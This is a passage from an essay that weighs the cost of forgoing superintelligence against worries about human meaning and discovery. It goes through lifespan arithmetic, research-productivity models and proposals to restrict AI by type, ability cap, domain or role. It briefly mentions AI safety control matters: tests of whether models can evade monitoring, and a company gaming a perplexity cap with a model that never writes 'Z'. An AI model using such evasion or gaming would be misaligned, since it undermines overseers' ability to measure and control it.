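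Häggström also objects that the paper looks almost entirely at people's well-being and hardly at what they want. A woman might rather die at 85 in a world that will need her grandchildren than live for centuries in one that won't. No quality weight for her own years captures that preference. Bostrom thinks concern for others roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people would want to hurry for their parents' sake. That answer covers concern about how long relatives live, but not wishes about what sort of world they live in. Häggström's criticism therefore supports the meaning-centred objection here, although nobody knows how many people have such wishes or how much life they would give up for them.

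He himself proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He has the risk of extinction in mind, but people who dread a world that doesn't need them could ask for the same veto. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure. People who object on grounds of meaning have a consent problem too, because nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would go without a cure to protect other people's vocations.

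### Would people really live for 1,400 years?

Bostrom has said that he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation from Swiss death rates and found that if everyone kept the mortality of a 30-year-old, half would live more than 1,759 years.

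Efimov and colleagues then asked what would happen if medicine could reverse every kind of ageing except somatic mutations, the random changes to DNA that build up in body cells throughout life and kill some of them. They modelled the body as a set of organs, each of which fails when too few of its cells remain. The liver replaces its lost cells and could keep working for thousands of years. Neurons and heart muscle cells do not divide to replace the ones that die, so the brain and heart would slowly lose cells until they failed. With the organs combined, the model gave a median lifespan of between 146 and 194 years, about twice what people reach now.

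For someone in their early thirties, that would mean roughly 110 to 160 more years. The break-even point would then lie between 25% and 35%, although this loosely compares a median with Bostrom's average. An objector would still have to believe that superintelligence takes away about two thirds or more of the value of a year. The model also rests on pessimistic assumptions about treatment. Efimov and colleagues leave out the mass replacement of cells as extravagant and regard editing the whole genome as extremely far from clinical use. That is a sensible view of human medicine in 2026, but a superintelligence might make such treatments practical much sooner.

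If superintelligence cured diseases and left ageing alone, the gain would be far smaller. *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* estimates that life expectancy at birth, which was 79.39 years, would rise by 8.13 years if nobody died of cardiovascular disease, 2.68 if nobody died of cancer, 0.88 if nobody died of respiratory disease and 0.24 if nobody died of diabetes. The gains are small because many of the people who die of these diseases are old and would soon die of something else.

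If a machine ended all deaths from cancer and did nothing else, a loss of meaning that lowered the quality of every year by a little over 3% would cancel out a newborn's average gain. This comparison understates the value of a cure, because it leaves out the suffering that cancer causes and averages people who would gain decades with people who would gain nothing. But it does show that most of the loss from stagnation in Bostrom's calculation comes from ageing. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could do much about ageing should think that we would lose far less by forgoing it than he suggests.

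### Medicine without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares object to arguments of this kind for a different reason, pointing out that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and other treatments can advance without superintelligence, and that narrower AI can speed up the work. The harm from giving up superintelligence is therefore only the disease and early death that it would prevent and these other advances would not. Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing against a machine that they expect to kill everyone, and they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. But their point applies equally to a safe machine.

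Progress in ordinary medicine means that the 40 years in the formula should be longer. If it added 20 years to the lives of people now alive, the break-even point would rise only from 3% to 4%. The chance that it defeats ageing altogether in their lifetimes matters much more. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that human researchers reach the same 1,400-year life expectancy in time. The average without superintelligence is then 176 years, and the break-even point is about 13%. With an even chance, the break-even point is 51%, so an objector who thinks superintelligence would halve the value of a year has a case.

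How likely this is remains very uncertain. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, describes rapid growth in research on ageing over the past ten years. The field began when biologists nearly doubled a worm's lifespan by silencing a single gene, and it now includes attempts to return adult cells to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a paper co-written by a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that any prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body is so tightly integrated that slowing ageing without serious side effects is exceedingly hard.

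Bostrom expects no large fall in death rates just before superintelligence arrives, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He concedes that a breakthrough against ageing would change his conclusions. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

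For the objector, the best possible outcome would be humans defeating ageing themselves. People would have both long lives and their work, and defeating ageing would be among the greatest achievements in history. But hoping for this isn't enough to justify forgoing superintelligence, because people who die before it happens won't benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest preserving the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them. They think an AI that could offer immortality could almost surely revive these people too, so brain preservation goes much better with a pause than with giving up superintelligence for ever.

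### Does a life need an end?

All these calculations count extra years as a gain, even if a reduced one. McKibben's remark that without mortality there is no time belongs to an older line of thought, on which extra years are not a gain. If death helps give a life its shape, most of the 1,400 years may be worth little, and we would then lose less by giving up superintelligence.

The best-known argument for this comes from Bernard Williams's 1973 paper "The Makropulos Case". Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play and an opera, has taken a potion that kept her at age 42 for 300 years, and she is bored, cold and ready to die. Williams thought that people's reasons to go on living come from what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. He argued that a person whose character stays the same will eventually use up everything that could matter to someone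 like her, and wrote that in this case "I would eventually have had altogether too much of myself". If her character instead changes enough for her to find new things worth doing, she is no longer the person who wanted to live.

Williams was writing about immortality, but Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, reads the argument as mainly against very long life, so it also applies to Bostrom's 1,400 years. Even so, Elina's story gives little support for forgoing superintelligence. If a person could enjoy 300 more years before boredom set in, the break-even point would be 40/300, or about 13%. Boredom also depends a good deal on the person, and anyone who had had enough could stop the treatment, as Elina finally gives up the potion. The other half of the dilemma is weaker still. Most people of 70 have changed a great deal since they were 15, and they are not usually sorry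 to have lived so long.

Behrendt finds a second danger in Williams's story, alienation from too much change, and connects it with the familiar complaint of older people that things are getting worse. Someone in this state still has things she cares about, but the world keeps replacing them, and she withdraws to protect what is left. If superintelligence changed the world too quickly for anyone to be bored, the added novelty would make this alienation worse. Rejuvenation might not help, because Behrendt is interested in how living for a long time affects a person, not in the effects of an ageing body. If she is right, some of the people whom superintelligence saved from death would come to feel like strangers, but it is harder to see why that would make their lives worth only a few per cent of what they had been.

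Samuel Scheffler's version is more about how people value things than whether they get bored. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he accepts that fearing death is reasonable, but argues that people could not stay confident in the value of what they do if they never died. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* sums up his view as the claim that valuing anything requires a moderate scarcity of time. For example, people have to choose between careers in medicine and music because they won't have time for both.

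John Danaher, discussing Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that people in this debate often talk past one another because they mean different things by an immortal life. The distinction matters here because nobody is immortal on Bostrom's assumptions. Half of people would be dead within about 970 years, and anyone could die tomorrow. They would have time for both medicine and music, but not for everything, and they could still lose the people they loved. Scheffler could reply that this is no longer a moderate scarcity. He would then need to explain why 80 years is about the right amount and 1,400 is too much, which an argument against living for ever does not do.

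A simpler view, which doesn't rely on boredom or scarcity, holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" and admits that it would favour a significantly later launch. But he suspects that people find it attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people still value life after 70, even when they are ill, but it can't show whether they would still value it after 900 years.

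Perhaps nobody can know in advance whether an ageless life would be better. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that neither side can be sure, including the philosopher Hans Jonas and the bioethicist Leon Kass, who were confident that mortality is a blessing. The paper concludes that it is not rational to devote human effort to ending ageing. But the same ignorance also weakens the case for giving up superintelligence on the grounds that long lives would be empty. Extending life also keeps the choice open, because a person who lives past 80 and dislikes it can refuse further treatment.

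None of these arguments justifies letting a woman die of cancer at 45. At most, they would remove the extra centuries from the comparison and leave the smaller gain of more people living out roughly a normal lifespan. That would greatly help the meaning-centred objection, because losing half of life's quality outweighs gaining 20 years but falls far short of outweighing 1,360. An objector who wants to forgo superintelligence on these grounds must therefore argue both that useful work and discovery make up a large part of what is good in an ordinary year, and that living far beyond the usual span is worth little even to someone who is healthy and wants to go on.

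## The cost in lost discovery and lost achievement

Someone might accept those deaths because they care more about discovery and achievement than about long life. They would still have to show that people would achieve more in the long run if nobody built superintelligence. That is not obvious, because people die with their work unfinished, research seems to be getting harder, and the number of people available to do it may soon start to fall.

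### Having knowledge and having found it

Knowledge is valuable for humanity to have, and there is separate value in a person having discovered it. The two have nearly always come together because people made the discoveries. Superintelligence would separate them, since people might learn from a machine what dark matter is and how life began. If humanity forgoes superintelligence, it will know less, but people will have discovered a larger share of what it knows.

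Suppose someone values both goods. Let *a* be the value of humanity having a given amount of new knowledge, and *b* the additional value if a human found it. With superintelligence, humanity eventually gains an amount *K*, all of it found by machines. Without superintelligence it gains a smaller amount *k*, of which people find a share *s* and weaker AI finds the rest. The first outcome is worth *aK* and the second is worth *ak* + *bsk*, so forgoing is better if

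*s* · *b*/*a* > *K*/*k* − 1

If superintelligence would bring ten times as much knowledge and people would otherwise find everything themselves, then finding knowledge has to be worth more than nine times as much as having it to justify giving superintelligence up. If weaker AI would make half the discoveries anyway, the threshold rises to eighteen times. Nobody can measure *k* and *s* precisely, but there is evidence about how large they might be.

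Knowing something can also involve more or less understanding. Klainerman points out that a proof may establish a fact while giving little insight into why it is true. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, in terms of the symmetries of the solutions. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's original proof. If AI supplied the proofs and people supplied the explanations, people would keep the better part of the work. It is reasonable to hope for this with the AI of 2026, but a superintelligence would presumably be good at explanations too.

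### Careers that end too soon

The mathematician Niels Henrik Abel died of tuberculosis at 26. Antibiotics would probably have given him decades more to do mathematics, and diseases that medicine still cannot cure cut researchers' careers short today.

Researchers may also be losing more of their careers to death than they used to. Economists have found that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and that research teams have grown, apparently because people must learn more before they can add anything new. There can be a lot to learn, since the complete proof in Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes runs to well over two thousand pages. Someone who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years for original work, and finishing at 35 instead would take away a quarter of that time. Few things would help human researchers more than longer healthy lives.

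A superintelligence able to provide those longer lives could also do the research, so the additional years would help only with achievements that do not depend on being first or on meeting a need. There could be many of these. For example, a woman could master thirty instruments over several centuries. Someone who wants as much achievement as possible, of any kind, should probably want superintelligence. The case for forgoing superintelligence therefore depends on a narrower concern with discovery and useful work.

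When someone dies early, humanity also loses fewer discoveries than that person does. After Abel died, his rival Carl Jacobi continued developing the functions they had both been studying. Others gained part of what Abel lost, because they could now make discoveries that he would have made first.

### Are discoveries getting harder to make?

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split economic growth into two factors, the number of researchers and research productivity, which is how much growth each researcher produces. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a constant number of researchers would keep the economy growing by the same percentage each year.

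In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) tested this first on the United States as a whole. They measured output as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. For input, they divided spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers, to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. Since the 1930s this number had risen 23-fold, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They put the decline at 5.3% a year, a rate at which productivity halves about every 13 years.

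They found that research productivity fell in most of the narrower cases too. By the time of the study, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity for new drugs halved about every 20 years. For cancer, it halved every 12 years if they counted clinical trials as the input, but every 116 years if they counted publications. By one of their two measures, cotton research became more productive.

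If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years and research effort stays constant, each year will bring about 5% fewer discoveries than the one before. However long people kept looking, all future discoveries would add up to 13/ln 2, or about 19 years' worth at today's rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate a half-life of 17 years if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, which would raise the total to about 25 years' worth.

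This example exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that research gets harder just because time passes. In the kind of model that Bloom and colleagues think fits their evidence, research gets harder because people have already made the easier discoveries. With constant effort, discoveries would come more slowly over time, so the difficulty would also increase more slowly. If research productivity starts out falling at 5.3% a year, *t* years of constant effort would produce as much discovery as ln(1 + 0.053*t*)/0.053 years at today's rate.

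| Years of constant effort | Total if productivity halves every 13 years regardless | Total if it falls only as discoveries accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 100 | 19 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 118 |

In the second version discovery never stops, although the first century brings almost as much as the next nine.

The measure also leaves out much of what the objector values. Bloom and colleagues count ideas by the percentage by which they raise productivity, so a proof about prime numbers or a new history of Rome hardly counts. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. We also can't infer much from the decline about how much each discovery is worth as an achievement. On Bradford's account, a discovery that once took one researcher and now takes eighteen may even be a greater achievement than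 before, because it is more difficult, though each of the eighteen can claim only part of it.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the usual reading of the evidence. They built a 45-year record of patenting by US firms and found that firms get more patents for a given amount of research than they used to. Firms whose patenting grows faster become more productive about as reliably as before. But the average growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

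If Fort and colleagues are right, the economy may be slowing for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of ideas, which is good news for anyone who wants people to go on discovering things. But patents are a rough measure, because a trivial one counts as much as a great one and firms have legal and commercial reasons to file more of them. The study also concerns companies, so it offers little evidence about whether physicists or historians are running out of good questions.

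### Fewer people to look

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short reply to Bloom and colleagues, argues that people also get better at finding ideas and that progress has tended to speed up over the long run. This is partly because more and more people have been looking for ideas, and that growth may not continue.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if the population shrinks. Charles Jones, who also worked on the study with Bloom, notes that women in rich countries were having about 1.7 children each on average, fewer than the two or so that would keep a population steady. In a model where ideas get harder to find as people discover more, he finds that a constant population would go on raising living standards without limit, though more and more slowly. A population that fell for ever would stop making progress. He calls this the Empty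 Planet result, and the final level of income, relative to today's, is

(1 + *g*/(*γη*))^(*γ*/*λ*)

Here *g* is the current rate of growth and *η* is the rate at which the population falls. He sets both at 1% a year. The number *γ*, about one third, represents how far a larger population raises living standards in the long run. The number *λ* represents how much faster research goes with more people, and he tries values of 1 and ¾. Income ends up roughly 60% to 90% higher than today, and knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level.

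At today's 1% growth, an income gain of that size equals about 46 to 62 years of progress, after which progress stops. This is a stronger reason to expect human discovery to end than the 19-year example, because it does not rely on research getting harder by itself. However, it assumes that the population will keep falling forever. Birth rates might recover, and Jones does not predict that they won't.

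His model also assumes that knowledge is never lost. When rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually lost complex tools, and bone tools had vanished by about 3,500 years ago, according to an account quoted in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*. The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, thought such episodes probably matter little for the world as a whole.

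Other things could slow the decline. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on the talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. Giving such people the chance to do research would add to both human achievement and knowledge without superintelligence. Jones's other hope is AI that helps researchers or replaces them. Someone who wants people to make the discoveries can welcome the help, but the more AI replaces researchers, the smaller *s* becomes.

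### Using up the open problems

So far the slowdown has counted against forgoing, because it makes *k* smaller. Someone who thinks of discoveries as a finite stock might count it in favor instead. Lederman fears that "mechanized minds" could fill all the empty space on the intellectual map, leaving no room for lives devoted to discovery. He compares this to polar exploration, which ended as a heroic pursuit soon after people could do it with motorized transport. Amundsen himself flew over the North Pole in an airship in 1926.

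Suppose 10,000 important discoveries remain within human reach. If people make 50 a year, the discoveries will last 200 years, or five successive 40-year careers. If machines make 1,000 a year, they will run out in ten years. Humanity ends up with the same knowledge either way, but thousands of people will have helped find it in the first case and perhaps a few hundred in the second. On this view, the difficulty of research is even an advantage, because the discoveries last longer and more people get a turn.

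Lederman gives the example of William Shanks, a mathematician who spent years calculating a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000, working in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could have produced the table in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but does not grieve for calculation by hand. One reason not to grieve is that mathematicians had better things to do, but we would lose that consolation if machines could do those things better too.

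If the stock of possible discoveries is finite, that is a reason to give up superintelligence only for the sake of discoveries that people would eventually make themselves. Some truths may be too complicated for any human to find. Without superintelligence, those truths would remain undiscovered, and nobody would gain the achievement of finding them. Human researchers would also eventually exhaust a finite stock, after which a ban would no longer protect anyone's chance to discover something.

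Klainerman would reject this picture because he thinks solving one problem reveals others. If he is right, a superintelligence would never run out of problems. But it could reach each new one before people did, so an endless supply of problems would not by itself leave anything for humans to find first.

AI had solved some famous mathematical problems by the end of 2026. Klainerman reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, used up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing, and that the company's October release contained hundreds of manuscripts. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with his company's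 AI, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

Giving up superintelligence now could not restore anyone's chance to be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But part of the achievement went to a human. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." People can also still work out why these results hold, as Galois did for Abel's, and the 17 million lines leave a good deal to explain.

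Much of mathematics also remains open. A Yam News report from late November listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem as unsolved, although OpenAI had published partial results on two of them. Other subjects may have more discoveries left to save for humans. Klainerman says that AI has affected mathematics more than any other science, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or for a telescope to be built. But AI has had these effects without superintelligence, so *s* could become very small even if humanity forgoes it.

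### Is stagnation a catastrophe?

Bostrom would count a world without superintelligence as a disaster even if its people were content. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction as an existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. In one version, which he calls plateauing, progress levels off somewhere above the present level but far below maturity. Forgoing superintelligence forever would very likely be a plateau, since a mature civilisation could presumably build it.

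Bostrom thinks never reaching technological maturity would be an enormous loss, because people could use mature technology to create so much of value, such as vast numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Someone who cares mainly about achievement need not agree. If machines brought humanity to technological maturity, people would not have earned the powers it gave them, and a civilisation that never reached it might contain more human achievement. But if human discovery itself stopped, as it does in Jones's model of a shrinking population, that person would have as much reason as Bostrom to call it a catastrophe.

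In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that progress may stall because innovation gets harder while the supply of researchers stops growing. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that he treats this as inevitable and assumes an upper limit to the Earth's population. MacAskill thinks stagnation would be dangerous because it could leave humanity with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but without the means to protect itself, for a very long time. He points out that a civilisation stuck with the technology of the 1920s would eventually have run out of fossil fuels.

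An achievement-centred view has to agree with him on this point, because people who have destroyed their civilisation will make few discoveries. A society without superintelligence would therefore need clean energy and good defences against pandemics, and it might manage both with human researchers and ordinary AI. Better universities and research funding would help too, but MacAskill says in the notes to *What We Owe The Future* that such reforms are very unlikely to raise the growth rate permanently. Even raising it from 1.5% to 2% for a hundred years would be enormously difficult, and it would leave people only about 1.6 times as rich as they would otherwise have been.

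Superintelligence could also cause stagnation. Danaher worries that people would lose the desire to change anything if machines provided every comfort, as happens to the passengers in the film *Wall-E*. Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, replies that stagnation is not bad in itself, provided people remain free to take up meaningful projects. He thinks stagnation is much worse in *Brave New World*, where the state exiles people who do not conform.

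By Sand's standard, a world that forgoes superintelligence could be slow but still good to live in, since people could spend their lives on any problem they liked except building a superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. If people built it safely, it might also be their greatest achievement. On an achievement-centred view, forgoing it would therefore be a real loss, but a small one compared with losing nearly every discovery people would have made later.

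### When forgoing fails by its own standard

Suppose, only for illustration, that superintelligence would eventually bring 500 years' worth of discovery at today's rate. With Jones's falling population, people would make 46 to 62 years' worth without it. Even if they made every discovery themselves, finding a discovery would have to be worth 7 to 10 times as much as having it to justify giving up superintelligence. If weaker AI made three quarters of the discoveries, finding one would have to be worth roughly 28 to 40 times as much as having it. With a steady population and a thousand years of constant effort, people would make about 75 years' worth, and without any help from AI, finding one would have to be worth a little under 6 times as much as having it.

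The case for forgoing superintelligence is therefore strongest when people keep having children, society keeps paying for research, and some rule stops existing AI from making most of the discoveries. Without such a rule, humanity could give up the cures and knowledge that superintelligence would bring and still lose the achievements it was trying to protect.

People admire discoveries more than solved crosswords largely because the findings are worth knowing. This counts against an objector who could otherwise avoid the arithmetic by saying that only finding knowledge matters and that having it is worth almost nothing. If it hardly matters whether anyone knows why stars burn, then working it out was little more than solving a very hard puzzle, and people could still solve hard puzzles in a world with superintelligence.

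## Confining AI to particular domains and roles

Giving up superintelligence would preserve human discovery only if a rule also stopped existing AI from making most discoveries. If people need such a rule anyway, it might be enough on its own, and they could still use advanced AI to cure diseases. The most detailed proposals for restricting AI come from people worried about safety, and the limits they propose are often the wrong ones for someone worried about meaning.

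### By type of system

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sorts AI systems by autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). He wants governments to prevent any system from having all three at or above the level of the best humans, because such a system could replace people altogether. Governments would cap the computation that companies use to train and run AI, hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and demand stronger safety guarantees as the risk rises.

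Aguirre would still allow a wide range of AI, which he calls Tool AI. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of one of the essay's chapters, lists AlphaGo among the least problematic systems because it was extremely capable but could only play Go. Tools with two of the properties would need more care, such as an "oracle", a clever and general system that answers questions but does nothing on its own initiative. Aguirre says nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist because we already have human ones, who should get powerful tools instead.

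Aguirre's reasons are mostly about safety. He fears war, concentrated power and loss of control, and thinks many of these dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. He also writes that most people don't want AI to replace them at work or fill their culture with content no human made. But the three properties measure danger, and a system that is quite safe can still take a great deal from people. AlphaGo is in his safest group, yet it was part of the reason Lee Sedol retired. An oracle with no autonomy could answer every open question in number theory for anyone who asked.

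### By level of ability

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, arguing that these would preserve individual agency and humanity's control over its future (OpenAI 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks they are really proposing no limits (Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the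 future*).

That criticism is harsh if the limits are meant as a safety plan, since limits that move can still slow an AI race. It is about right if they are meant to protect meaning. The limits would rise as engineers learned to control stronger systems, so they would not hold back a safe superintelligence, which is what the meaning-centred objection is about.

Altman and Brockman do say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which leaves room for other reasons. They also warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Lederman similarly fears great projects that people like him can't follow, but he is concerned with taking part, whereas they are concerned with who governs.

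As a measure of ability they suggest perplexity, an idea that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward a week earlier. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If it gave the *N* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

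Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wants to share measurements, but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. According to his figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, just over 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

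Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. For example, a model that could never write the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would give some words a probability of zero. They support the proposal anyway, as a first standard that others could improve. Kaplan would rather combine a score for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

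This argument is about safety, but Kaplan's criticism matters even more to someone who wants to protect human discovery. Models learn to do science largely through reinforcement learning, which a cap on pretraining would not limit. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that such a cap would even give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan's own measures would be better for safety but not much better for meaning, because an average over many tests cannot show whether a system is about to overtake people in geometry or surgery.

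### By domain or role

Someone concerned with meaning might prefer to reserve some activities for people, for example by allowing AI in medicine but not in pure mathematics. There is little safety reason for such a rule, since an AI that proves theorems about knots poses little danger. Ordinary chess tournaments already reserve play for humans, and correspondence chess suggests what can happen when AI help is allowed. Its international federation lets players consult engines, and nearly all games between the strongest players now end in draws.

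A restriction by role would allow AI in every field but limit what it did there. AI could check people's work, give hints, or withhold answers it already had. Klainerman comes closest to proposing this for the sake of meaning. He would be glad for machines to do more of the technical work of proof while mathematicians look for the ideas that guide it, much as natural scientists already rely on computers for calculation. He also proposes an academic consortium that would give mathematicians powerful AI tools and guarantee that their unpublished ideas are protected.

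For safety, Aguirre also wants people to be closely involved in what a system does and to make the important decisions themselves. An AI that discovered a cure and waited for a doctor to approve it could satisfy that rule and still leave an achievement gap. To preserve meaning, people would have to do some of the discovery themselves as well as approve the results.

An AI that checks people's work leaves more of it to them than an AI that gives hints. A program can verify a proof line by line without being able to find one. To give good hints, a machine must have at least part of the answer, and even a very small hint can help a lot. Chess players find a winning move much more easily in a puzzle than in a game, because they know the puzzle has one.

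Having an AI withhold answers is stranger, but people can work well under that arrangement. In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, copied two famous unsolved statistics problems from the blackboard, mistook them for homework and solved them. He made the effort even though he believed his professor knew the answers, so that belief does not always destroy the reason to try. But Dantzig was training to become a statistician, and a student who expects to remain a student for life has less to look forward to.

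### Which losses remain

The table applies the four restrictions to the five losses. The columns for domains and roles cover cases where superintelligence exists. The other two restrictions, if permanent, would mean giving it up.

| Loss | Tool AI only | Ceiling on ability | Reserved domains | Limited roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being first to discover | Remains wherever a tool can give the answer | Remains for problems below the ceiling | Prevented inside the domain | Prevented if AI only checks; uncertain if it already has the answer |
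| Meeting other people's real needs | Partly prevented, since people direct the tools | Remains for work below the ceiling | Prevented inside the domain, but those in need may get worse service | Partly prevented |
| Being among the best | Remains for any skill with a superhuman tool | Remains for skills below the ceiling | Remains | Remains |
| Having a reason to make the effort | Remains where a better tool is available | Remains for tasks below the ceiling | Prevented if the rule binds everybody | Remains if anyone can ask for the whole answer |
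| Taking part in shared projects | Mostly prevented | Partly prevented | Prevented inside the domain | Mostly prevented |

Restricting AI to particular domains best protects shared projects, because people can usually follow work that they direct themselves. It does nothing about the loss that comes from the existence of a stronger machine. A mathematician whose field was reserved for humans would still know that a system confined to medicine could do her life's work in a weekend. She would be like the Go champions whom AI surpassed, most of whom have kept playing.

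As with the surgeons' code, a rule that bound only her profession would not restore her reason to make the effort. To do that, the rule would also have to stop the machine from proving theorems for engineers.

### A superintelligence that limits its own help

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky considers how a superintelligence might help people without taking over their lives. He describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future while understanding at least some of how one's actions lead to results. A helper also steers that future, in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave most of the steering to the person they help, but a superintelligence could do all of it. It would therefore have to limit itself to improving the general conditions of life and let people manage within them.

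This approach restricts AI by role, but the AI applies the restriction itself, so people would not need to write a rulebook or inspect laboratories. The problem arises when a person fails at a task the AI has left to them. Suppose a superintelligence leaves surgery to Conti's surgeon, and a patient starts to die during an operation. If the superintelligence doesn't step in, the patient dies so that the surgeon can have a vocation. If it does, it will presumably do so every time, and then no patient's survival really depends on the surgeon.

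As a compromise, a superintelligence could prevent deaths and serious suffering but leave smaller problems to people. This fits Lederman's view of small matters of care. People would still need one another for comfort, company, teaching and a good meal. But Conti's idea of vocation is about saving lives and finding things out, so hosting dinners would not replace a surgeon's vocation.

In her Vox column *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*, Sigal Samuel finds an older version of the idea in the philosopher of religion John Hick's notion of "epistemic distance", according to which God deliberately stays out of human affairs to some degree so that people can develop their own agency. She suggests that the same should perhaps hold for AI, since people create meaning partly by making choices, and a system that decided everything for them might take that meaning away.

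The comparison with Hick's God is more helpful for choices than for achievement. Hick's God stays hidden, so people can live without being sure that he exists. Everyone would know that a superintelligence existed unless its makers had hidden it from the start. Even if it kept quiet about what it knew, it could not give the surgeon back the belief that nobody else could do better. Hick also developed his idea as part of an explanation of why God allows suffering, which many people find hard to accept when the suffering is a child's cancer. The makers of an AI would have less of an excuse for allowing such suffering, because they could change its instructions at any time.

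### Borders that leak

Reserving one field for people and opening another to AI assumes that work in the two can be kept separate. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a function from its totals along straight lines, with no medical use in mind. In 1963 the physicist Allan Cormack, who didn't know about Radon's paper, solved much the same problem for X-rays, and the solution became part of the theory behind the CT scanner.

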